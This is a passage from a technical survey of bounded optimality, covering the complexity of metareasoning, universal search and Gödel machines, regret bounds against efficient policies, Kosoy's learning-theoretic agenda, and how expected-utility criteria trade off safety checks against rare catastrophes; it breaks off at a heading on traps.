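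An agent also has to choose which action to evaluate when it can't predict what it will find. In one example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. Not digging is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 and has a one-in-eight chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each has an even chance of being at its site. The robot has five units of time. The gold and copper tests take two units each, and the silver test takes three. Only the gold test makes mistakes, one time in 15. The best plan is to test for silver, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This plan averages 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without tests.

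Choosing the first test is NP-hard even if each action allows only one test and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. In the proof, one action is certain to be worth 0, and each of the others is probably worth −1 but has a small chance of being worth 1. The agent gains only if it finds an action worth 1, and its chance of doing so is almost exactly the sum of the small chances for the actions it tests. It therefore has to choose the tests that make this sum as large as possible within its limited time, which is the knapsack problem again.

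The remaining choice is which tests to run to identify the state of the world. A robot at a gap in the floor might face a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and acting on a wrong guess would destroy it. It can run a few tests, such as dropping an object and listening for it to land. Suppose each state determines the result of every test, and only one state is worth recognising. The robot then needs a small set of tests that together rule out every other state. Finding the smallest such set is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

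If chance also affects the answers, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. The proof uses a game in which a player and a random process take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the player tries to make the formula true. The robot's choice of test corresponds to the player's move, and the answer corresponds to the random process's move. Each answer rules out the states that represent parts of the formula already satisfied, so the robot can identify its state only if the whole formula is true. Even writing down a solution can be impractical, because a plan that depends on the answers to 30 yes-or-no tests can have a billion branches.

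Conitzer and Sandholm suggest looking for fast approximations and easier special cases, and they do not see these results as an argument against metareasoning. A designer with one machine and one task may have an easy instance of the problem, and a bounded-optimal program does not have to make these choices perfectly.

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time have no polynomial-time algorithm. John Binder's bound for the mail sorter does not depend on this assumption, because it counts lookups of the deadline distribution, not computing steps. If the n rules take 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, each of the 2ⁿ possible selections has a different total running time, so the distribution's values at exponentially many times could matter. A designer who has a formula for the distribution may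 avoid the bound, as with the exponential deadlines.

### Small controllers that see only part of the world

A controller without memory chooses each action based only on its current observation, so it must act the same way in all states that produce the same observation. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best such controller is NP-hard.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find truth values for the variables that make every clause true. Now imagine an environment that picks a clause at random and shows the controller its three variables one at a time. The controller answers "true" or "false" to each, and scores 1 if at least one answer makes the clause true. Without memory, it can't tell which clause a variable came from, so it has to treat the variable the same way every time. Its answers therefore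 amount to one set of truth values, and a perfect controller exists exactly when the formula has a solution. (Answering at random doesn't help it reach a perfect score.)

In this environment, certifying that a controller is adequate is easy, since a computer can count how many clauses come out true. Finding a good controller can be hard even if the designer doesn't insist on the best. If each clause has three different variables, random answers make seven-eighths of the clauses true on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to beat this by any fixed margin, even when some set of answers makes every clause true.

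Controllers with memory can do better, but planning for them is harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps, no procedure can always decide whether some plan reaches a given score.

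### Universal methods and their price

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that works for any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the resulting bound:

T_U(x) ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T_A(x)

Here A is the best program for the task, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_A(x) and T_U(x) are the times that A and the universal method take on problem x. The universal method is at most about a million times slower than A if A is 20 bits long, and at most about a trillion times slower if A is 40 bits long.

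Levin search's slowdown is a constant factor, which asymptotic bounded optimality ignores. If a machine's programs have at most L bits, Levin search on a machine 2^L times as fast solves every checkable problem at least as quickly as any program on the original machine. For the chess computer's memory, the speed-up would be 2^(2²⁶), the kind of enormous factor that Russell and Subramanian would not accept.

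Achille and Soatto argue that learning makes universal search faster. Experience with related problems can shorten the description of a good solution, and each bit removed halves the search time. Data that removes 30 bits could therefore make the search about a billion times faster.

Levin search also needs a way to check answers. A computer can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, but it has no similar test for whether a steering command was the best one available. Hutter's time-bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, uses proofs about programs instead of such a check, but its time per turn also grows as 2ˡ.

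Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, applies proof search to its own code. It starts with an ordinary program for choosing actions, a second program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility function. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. This comparison takes into account the better rewrites that further search might find, so an improvement on the current code may not be enough to justify a change.

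The guarantee covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. The machine may not find a useful proof in the time available, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof from its axioms. Without a proof, the machine keeps its original program, which runs more slowly because the proof search uses some of the computing time. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

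### Certifying a score

To certify an average score, a designer can run the program on randomly chosen problems. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 15,000 problems are enough to be 95% confident that the true average is at most 0.01 below the test average. The program's length doesn't affect this number, provided the designer fixed the program before the test and the test problems are typical of those the program will meet.

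A worst-case score is harder to certify. A program that reads a 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion a second. There is probably no general shortcut, because a program could check its input against a 3-SAT formula and fail only if the input is a solution. Proving that this program never fails would mean proving that the formula has no solution.

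Designers can avoid having to certify arbitrary programs by writing a program together with its proof and rejecting designs they can't prove adequate. They may give up some performance, but they don't have to compare the chosen program with all its rivals.

### Certifying that no rival is better

Suppose a computer can calculate any program's average score in polynomial time. If some program scores above v, anyone can prove it by presenting that program and calculating its score. Proving that a program is optimal requires showing that no program scores higher, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists think there isn't one, a conjecture written NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then in any proof system, some optimal programs have no short proof that they are optimal.

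Comparing a program with the ideal agent sometimes gives an easy proof that the program is optimal. If it scores as much as a perfectly rational agent would, no program on any machine can do better. For example, a table of perfect replies in noughts and crosses is optimal against a perfect opponent. *dtControl2+ε* uses the same kind of comparison for small decision trees.

When the hardware keeps every program well below the ideal, the designer needs to prove a lower bound on the time or memory that any program for the task requires. General theories of bounded rationality face open problems here, as Orton's factoring games show. The highest possible score in such a game depends on how large a number the best program can factor in the time allowed, which nobody knows. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter avoids such questions because the designer already knows each network's quality and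 run time.

Complexity theorists often assume that one problem is hard and prove that others must then be hard too. Lance Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He accepted that researchers couldn't be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought no one was likely to disprove them soon. One of his examples was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted ten years later.

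### The results of October and November 2026

The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) says that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, concerns clauses with more variables and implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH refutes both. OpenAI's models found an algorithm whose running time Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring less important factors, it is:

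2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c above 0 the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, and its algorithm counts the solutions as well.

The refutation does not help real machines solve 3-SAT faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has almost 40,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL, a standard technique in practical 3-SAT solvers.

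The refutation does matter for proofs that relied on ETH or SETH. The table shows where several hardness claims stand:

| Claim | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker can decide whether any given program on an unlimited machine will open the valve | Proof | Stands |
| Optimising the mail sorter can take exponentially many lookups | Proof | Stands |
| Dividing time among algorithms and choosing tests are NP-hard | Proof | Stands; rules out polynomial-time methods if P ≠ NP |
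| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps | ETH | False |
| Finding k people who all know each other, among n people, takes n to a power proportional to k | ETH | Lost this support, may still be true |
| Finding a perpendicular pair among n vectors takes nearly n² steps | SETH | Lost this support, may still be true |
| For many optimisation problems, slightly better approximations than the standard method's are NP-hard | Unique Games Conjecture | Proved |
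| The Fourier transform of N samples takes about N log N operations | No faster method since 1965 | False for linear circuits |

Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of n numbers add up to a target. The best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subset Sum is a special case of the knapsack problem, so the refutation doesn't help with the knapsack problems that Conitzer and Sandholm used either. The refutation does change the theory for the memoryless controllers, because deciding whether a perfect controller exists in the clause environment is the same problem as 3-SAT and so no longer takes exponential time in the number of variables.

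Another result from the same period shows that settling for an approximate optimum does not always make the search easy. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved in October, makes even a slightly better approximation NP-hard for many optimisation problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

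A proof that a program is optimal can depend on which other programs it is compared with. One example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The standard fast method takes about N log N operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern that this is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for methods in which no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value. The standard method meets this condition, so it is optimal within that class. The proof does not cover all programs, however, and in November OpenAI's models proved that about N√(log N) operations are enough if the constants can be of any size.

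The practical gain is small. By Maier's estimate, the new method could reduce the computation for a transform of a million samples by at most a factor of four to five, before counting its overheads. The estimate also ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates on real hardware. A similar surprise came in October for integer multiplication. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that mathematicians widely believed n log n steps to be optimal for multiplying n-digit binary numbers. An AI-generated paper now claims an algorithm that reduces the number of steps by a factor of a small power of log n. Harvey considers the claim plausible but has not checked most of the details.

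The Fourier result also includes a lower bound of about N√(log N) operations for every circuit that combines values two at a time into weighted sums, whatever constants it uses. A proof of optimality needs this kind of bound, which covers all rivals in a broad class. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI proved another lower bound, that no circuit of polynomial size made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix. The new bounds for Boolean circuits, which are closer to real hardware, are much weaker. For example, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirms with computer-checked proofs that a circuit for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow slightly faster than the list.

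P versus NP remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. In a post of 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but it would not identify the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer, because P versus NP is about how running times grow as problems get ever larger, and that computer has a fixed size.

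## Can low regret against efficient policies stand in for bounded optimality?

Learning theorists pursue an easier goal than proving that a program is the best on its machine. They choose a set of policies, the comparison class, and prove that a learning program earns nearly as much reward as the best policy in it. The shortfall is the program's *regret*. If the class contained every policy that a computer can run in, say, polynomial time, low regret would mean that the learner does about as well as any efficient program, and nobody would need to know which program is best.

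### A small price in data

In the simplest setting, a learner chooses one of N policies to follow in each of T rounds, then sees the loss, between 0 and 1, that each policy would have had in that round. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) defines the learner's average regret as its expected average loss minus the lowest average loss that any single policy would have had over the same rounds.

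The learner has to randomise. If its choices were predictable, an opponent could give a loss of 1 to whichever policy it was about to choose and 0 to the rest. Over T rounds the learner would lose T, while at least one of the N policies would lose no more than T/N.

The exponential-weights method gives every policy a weight of 1 at the start. After each round it multiplies each weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate, and it chooses policies with probabilities proportional to their weights. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The total starts at N and can't end below the weight of the best policy alone. If L is the learner's total expected loss and L\* is the best policy's total loss, then:

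e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and therefore L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives:

Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that this matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret. The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so the designer doesn't need a probability distribution over environments. This is an advantage over bounded optimality, which can't be defined without one.

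If the comparison class is all programs of 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but ln N is only 693, so over a million rounds the regret is at most about 18,600, or 1.9% per round. Doubling the programs' length would raise the bound by a factor of only 1.4. Even for programs that fill the eight-megabyte chess computer, about 67 billion rounds would bring the bound on average regret down to 1.9%. But to update the weights for the 1,000-bit programs, the learner has to run more than 10³⁰⁰ programs in every round.

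### Can the learner avoid running every policy?

Hazan and Koren measure the total computing time a learner needs before its average regret falls below ε. With N policies, exponential weights needs roughly N/ε². Their algorithm cuts this to roughly √N/ε² by using an *optimisation oracle*, a hypothetical device that instantly returns the policy with the lowest loss on any mixture of past rounds. The algorithm tries about √N policies at random and combines the best of them with policies that have recently been in the lead.

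They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Pushing the average regret below one-half takes about √N steps in the worst case, even with the oracle. For the 1,000-bit programs, that is 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The proof is based on how much information each oracle call can reveal, so it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved hardness assumption.

If each round's data came independently from one distribution, a learner with the oracle would need only about log N examples, because the policy that did best on the sample would probably remain good. This reasoning fails when the data can follow any pattern, because the policy with the best record so far can keep changing.

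A learner can handle a large class of policies when their losses are related. For example, a city may have billions of routes between two points, but the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. A learner can track the total delay seen on each road, add random noise to each total, and take the route with the smallest sum of these noisy totals. Arbitrary programs have no such structure, so one program's losses may give no information about another's.

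A learner can also spend computing time to reduce its regret. Falck and Orton (2022), in *Trading Off Resource Budgets For Improved Regret Bounds*, let it run B policies in each round and keep the best result, while still comparing it with the best single policy. Their algorithm adds noise to each policy's total loss and runs the B policies that then look best. It has high regret in a round only if the eventual leader is missing from all B places, which becomes rapidly less likely as B grows. The bound is:

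Regret ≤ 2 · T^(1/(B+1)) · (1 + ln N)^(B/(B+1))

Suppose the policies are 1,000 programs for solving logic problems, and the learner faces a million problems. The table shows how many more problems the learner might fail to solve, on average, than the best single program.

| Solvers run on each problem | Limit on extra failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 790 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 110 |
| 14 | 35 |

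The table assumes that the learner later finds out how all 1,000 solvers would have done, which may take more computing than solving the problems did. If it sees only the results of the solvers it ran, it has to estimate the rest. If it does so by testing one randomly chosen solver on each problem, the bound grows with a power of the number of solvers instead of its logarithm.

Falck and Orton prove a similar result for schedules that run several solvers in turn. Over T problems, an older method guarantees only about 63% of the reward of the best fixed schedule with the same budget, minus a regret that grows as √T. The new method comes close to the full reward of the best fixed schedule when given a budget (ln T)² times as large, which is about 190 times as large for a million problems. Asymptotic bounded optimality also allows extra computing speed, but only by a constant factor, whereas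 the factor here grows with the number of problems.

### When actions change what happens next

So far, the losses in each round have not depended on the learner's earlier choices, but for most agents they do. Suppose a delivery robot damages a wheel in its first minute, so that every route is slow for the rest of the year. Ordinary regret compares the robot's routes with other routes driven on the same damaged wheel, so the robot may have very low regret even though it damaged the wheel itself.

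*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that a learner could keep ordinary regret low by repeating an action that gives every option a loss of 1 in the following round, because the alternatives then look just as bad. The paper proposes *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by following the comparison policy from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the learner.

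No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Suppose that a learner whose first action is "left" loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, and that any other learner loses nothing. Over T rounds, a learner that starts with "left" with probability p has an expected loss of about pT, while one that always goes right loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions in a given round have the same loss. This environment is a trap because the learner can't know in advance which first action leads to the later losses.

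The guarantee can be recovered when losses depend only on the last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds, so that the effects of earlier choices fade within the block. This converts an algorithm whose regret grows as √T into one whose policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Cutting the average regret per round by a factor of ten then takes 1,000 times as many rounds, instead of 100 times. The effects of wearing down a machine or losing a customer can last much longer than any practical block.

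### Kosoy's search for a broad and tractable prior

In the *learning-theoretic agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy is trying to extend regret bounds to agents that model a complicated world and make long-term plans. The eventual aim, according to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is to prove that methods for aligning AI agents work under clearly stated assumptions.

The programme starts from AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but no computer can use it. Reinforcement learning has efficient algorithms with regret bounds for Markov decision processes with few states, but a world of 100 objects, each with ten possible conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ states. Kosoy wants a prior that covers more than these small processes but that a computer can still use. One candidate builds environments out of parts that don't affect each other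 and nests fast processes inside slow ones. A computer can find the best policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the search for such a prior among its open questions. The success of neural networks suggests that one exists. Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that the real world seems to have properties that make it learnable, but that nobody has described them mathematically.

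In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove a broad guarantee for a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI builds on. Their learner observes a sequence that an unknown s-bit program generates within t steps. Once the number of rounds exceeds a constant times s/(ε²δ), the learner's probabilities for the next item are within ε of the correct ones in all but a fraction δ of rounds. A version for decisions chooses actions whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum, provided that the actions don't influence the sequence.

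The learner runs in polynomial time for any fixed δ, but the bound on its running time depends on t^(1/δ). With t = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, t^(1/δ) is 10³⁰. The theorem also assumes that a computer can efficiently estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string, which would follow if NP problems were easy on average.

If secure encryption is possible, no efficient learner can have low regret against every efficient policy. Hirahara and Nanashima cite earlier proofs that anyone who can learn every efficiently generated distribution can also break one-way functions, the easy-to-compute but hard-to-reverse functions that encryption depends on. For example, consider a fast program that turns a secret 128-bit key into a stream of bits that looks random. A policy containing the key predicts every bit. Exponential weights would nearly match it, with an average regret of at most 0.7% over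 a million bits, but only by running 2¹²⁸ policies, one for each possible key. If the encryption is secure, an efficient learner is wrong about half the time.

### Guessing passwords

Unlimited computing would not remove every obstacle. Suppose an environment's description has K bits and an agent can get from any state to any other in about τ steps, which rules out traps. One might hope for a regret bound that is polynomial in K and τ and grows more slowly than T, such as Kτ√T.

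A password game is a counterexample. The agent types bits into a terminal. A wrong password returns it to the start, and the right one gives it a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays logged in. If the password has 40 random bits, the agent can try only about 2% of the possible passwords in a trillion steps, so its expected regret against a policy that contains the password is about 980 billion. The bound Kτ√T is only 40 billion, even with a generous 1,000 bits allowed for the whole description. Longer passwords widen the gap exponentially, so changing the powers in the formula doesn't help.

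Exponential weights seemed to work with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies because the learner saw how each would have done, but here it sees only the result of its own guess. Kosoy hopes to repair the bound by separating the structured part of a description, such as the rules of the game, from the random part, such as the password. Regret could then grow polynomially with the structured part and exponentially with the random part. This division seems right, because no amount of intelligence helps an agent guess a random number.

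### Environments that no hypothesis describes

An agent that considers only environments it can simulate will rarely include the real one, because the world contains other computers, some as powerful as the agent's own. Kosoy addresses this problem with hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses the example of an urn where the chance of drawing a red ball lies between two limits. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, a bet that pays 1 on red has a worst-case value of 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on any non-red ball has a worst-case value of 0.4. The agent would prefer a guaranteed 0.45 to either bet.

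*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends regret bounds to hypotheses of this kind. In one class, each hypothesis assigns one recommended action to each state. It implies only that, if the agent takes that action, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least some constant, and it makes no predictions about the other actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes working agents for finite problems, whose hypotheses add a fixed offset to each probability distribution.

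The drawback is a weaker standard of comparison. If the true hypothesis guarantees only that one lever yields an average reward of at least 0.6, an agent that earns 0.6 has no regret, even if another lever would have yielded 0.9. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges that competing with a worst-case value is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. This may be a good tradeoff for safety, because a safety case needs a guaranteed minimum, though that minimum is only as high as the one the hypothesis guarantees.

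### Learning about computations

A limited agent is also uncertain about mathematics, including what its own programs will output. Kosoy proposes to give an agent, besides its sensors and motors, an internal channel for running programs and seeing their results. It could then learn that a certain route planner usually finishes within a second, just as it learns that a certain road is usually clear. Most of these experiments do no lasting harm, so the agent can learn by trial and error. AISI lists a performance bound for such agents as another open question.

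Ordinary probability theory is little help here, because it requires an agent that is certain of some axioms to be certain of all their consequences. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with one that a computer can meet. Their method, *logical induction*, treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. It ensures that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount. In time, the prices reflect any pattern that an efficient strategy could exploit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory does not establish an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, or usefully estimate how much computing it will need for a task.

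*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent's estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must also have tested that hypothesis often enough to show that its promises are false.

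Suppose the agent can take either a known payment x, which varies between rounds, or a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. A perfect reasoner would calculate the digit, but a real agent can't. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x, and another always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one-half. If the digits are effectively random to the agent, both promises hold on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting either hypothesis. It therefore has to earn at least the larger of x and one-half on average, which means learning to take x whenever x is above one-half.

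Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids its promised reward, up to the limit of its funds. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that overpromise run out of funds. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is permanently excluded.

The agent always needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take that option, so it would never show that the prediction was false.

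They reject regret as a standard, partly because of a problem in which the agent chooses between two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always plays safe earns 0.5 per round, but its ordinary regret is also 0.5 per round, because the other option is counted as paying 1. An agent that alternates between the options lowers its regret to 0.25, but also earns only 0.25 per round. Their criterion makes the agent play safe. Policy regret also favors playing safe, since a program that always took the other option would earn nothing. Ordinary regret is reasonable if the agent can make random choices that the environment can't predict.

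The criterion also guarantees that if an efficient program can identify in every round an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. It does not limit how long this takes. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives hypothesis i 1/(t · i²) in round t. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate the 0.5 it needs to outbid a reliable rival. An allowance that shrinks as 1/√t would reduce this to a few hundred rounds.

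Low regret against efficient policies also does not determine how agents that achieve it behave towards each other. In a repeated game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents may learn to cooperate or to defect, and both outcomes satisfy the criterion.

### What does the substitute leave out?

Low regret and bounded optimality both rest on the sensible principle of comparing a program only with programs that could actually run. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that they can build an agent that meets their criterion for any list of efficient hypotheses, whereas a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to find. But their criterion only requires the agent to behave well eventually.

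A regret bound against efficient policies does not account for how long the agent takes on a real machine. "Polynomial time" covers a program that answers in a millisecond and one that takes a century, and the bound assumes that each round waits until the learner is ready. To use exponential weights over single networks, Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter would have to run all 40 of its networks on each letter, which takes 820 seconds on one chip. Its regret would be low in theory while the letters piled up, but the delay would lower its score under the definition of bounded optimality.

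Because the learner uses extra computing, the guarantee shows only that a program on a large machine does about as well as the best of some smaller programs. The large machine might still do much better with other software. Asymptotic bounded optimality has the same weakness, but it fixes one constant speed-up that works against every rival, while exponential weights needs a speed-up proportional to the number of rivals.

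Low regret can be a worthwhile substitute when the list of policies to compare against is short, such as a developer's 20 stopping rules for a language model. Exponential weights needs up to 20 times as much computing as a single rule, but over a million problems its average loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most 0.12%. This bound holds even if the mix of problems changes, provided that the learner's choices don't affect which problems come next.

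That 0.12% is an average over a million problems, and AISI warns that such a bound allows individual errors. The size of the worst error also matters. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses of up to L, and the best bound it gives is L times as large. If an ordinary mistake adds a loss of at most 1 and a crash adds 1,000, the limit on total regret for the 20 rules rises from about 1,200 to 1.2 million, which allows 1,200 more crashes than the best rule would have had.

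## Does the program that is best on average avoid rare catastrophes?

Bounded optimality, like the regret bound for the 20 stopping rules, concerns averages, so a disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. The best program may therefore allow a disaster that it could easily have prevented.

### A check that costs more than it saves

Suppose a program handles one task per episode. In one episode in ten million, a disaster happens unless the program first runs a safety check. The check always works, but the delay lowers utility by 0.02 in every episode. If a disaster lowers utility by D, the check prevents an average loss of D/10,000,000 per episode. The program with the highest expected utility therefore runs the check only if D is more than 200,000.

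If the designer sets D, the loss from one disaster, at 150,000, the bounded-optimal program skips the check. Over a billion episodes, this saves 20 million and causes about 100 disasters, for a total loss of 15 million. This can happen even if the utility function is correct. Skipping the check yields a net gain of 5 million by the designer's own figures, so a program that ran the check could not be bounded-optimal.

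A perfectly rational agent computes instantly, so it would run the check however small D was. Running the check lowers the program's value only because a real machine needs time for it, and the loss grows as computing time gets scarcer. On a machine half as fast, the delay doubles, so the loss is 0.04 and D has to exceed 400,000 to justify the check. If the program has no time to spare before a deadline, the check displaces some other step. If that step was worth 0.3 per episode, D has to exceed 3 million. The losses from separate checks also add up. If each episode is worth 1, fifty checks against fifty unlikely disasters reduce that to zero, even at the original speed.

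### Penalties, rules and limits

The simplest remedy is to raise the penalty D. With D at a million, the best program runs the check. But suppose each episode earns 1 and carries a one-in-a-billion chance of an equally bad disaster that no check can prevent. Once D exceeds 980 million, the best program does nothing. The designer also needs a good estimate of the preventable disaster's probability. A designer who believes it happens once in a hundred million episodes would choose a program that skips the check even with D at a million.

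Large penalties also weaken other guarantees. The 2δ limit on the loss from assuming a slightly wrong distribution over environments grows in proportion to the range of utilities. If δ = 0.01, a disaster has utility −1,000,000 and a successful task has utility 1, the limit is about 20,000 per episode.

Alternatively, the designer can forbid programs that skip the check and look for the best of the rest. If the rule requires only that the check run in every episode, the best permitted program may act first and check afterwards, since this avoids the delay. It is safer to build the check into the machine, so that the hardware blocks every action until the check has passed. No program in the feasible set can then skip it, and the definition of bounded optimality applies to the new machine without any change. However, every program then loses 0.02 in every episode, however bad the disaster would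 be, and the designer has to know in advance which check is needed. The designer doesn't need to know this to set a rule about results, such as "never cause this disaster", but proving that a program obeys such a rule may be very hard, and perhaps no program does.

A third option is to limit the probability of disaster. The designer then doesn't have to put a number on the harm, but the best program will usually use up the full limit. If the limit is one disaster in 20 million episodes, the best program runs the check in every other episode. The checks lower utility by an average of 0.01 per episode, and about 50 disasters still occur in a billion episodes. Limits per episode can also look stricter than they are. If the probability of disaster is one in a billion per episode, the chance of at least one disaster in a billion episodes is 63%.

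### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists several criteria that are more sensitive to risk than expected utility, such as one with a penalty that grows exponentially with the loss. Another is *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. The table shows how large D must be before each criterion favours the check, assuming all episodes without a disaster go equally well.

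| Criterion | Favours the check if D exceeds |
|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 200,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% of lifetimes, each a billion episodes long | 157,000 |
| Average of e^(loss/1,000), to be minimised | 5,300 |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 2,000 |
| Worst possible episode | 0.02 |

The worst 1% of episodes include all the disasters, so each disaster counts 100 times as much as in the ordinary average. The same measure has little effect on whole lifetimes, because a lifetime has 100 disasters on average and about 128 in the worst 1% of cases. A designer who uses conditional value at risk therefore has to decide what counts as one outcome, and this choice can matter more than the percentage.

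The measure also favors too much caution about ordinary failures. Suppose a program gains 1 point in 99% of episodes and loses 1 point in the rest. It averages 0.98, but its worst 1% of episodes average −1, so the measure ranks it below a program that stays idle and scores 0.

Worst-case optimality is the strictest criterion. It favours the program whose lowest possible score is highest, and it works well if some program can always avoid disaster. Often none can. If a child may step out one metre in front of a moving car, no program can stop in time. Every program then has the same worst score, so all of them are worst-case optimal, including one that never brakes. (The worst-case form of asymptotic bounded optimality has the same problem.)

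One solution is to restrict the environments, for example to roads where every obstacle is visible from 40 metres away, and to promise nothing about other roads. Another is to measure how far each program falls short of the best possible result in each environment, and to judge it by its largest shortfall, called its worst-case regret. Braking hard for the child then counts as a success even if the car hits them. But worst-case regret also becomes uninformative when an agent has to learn about its environment and can make mistakes that it can't undo.

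### Traps

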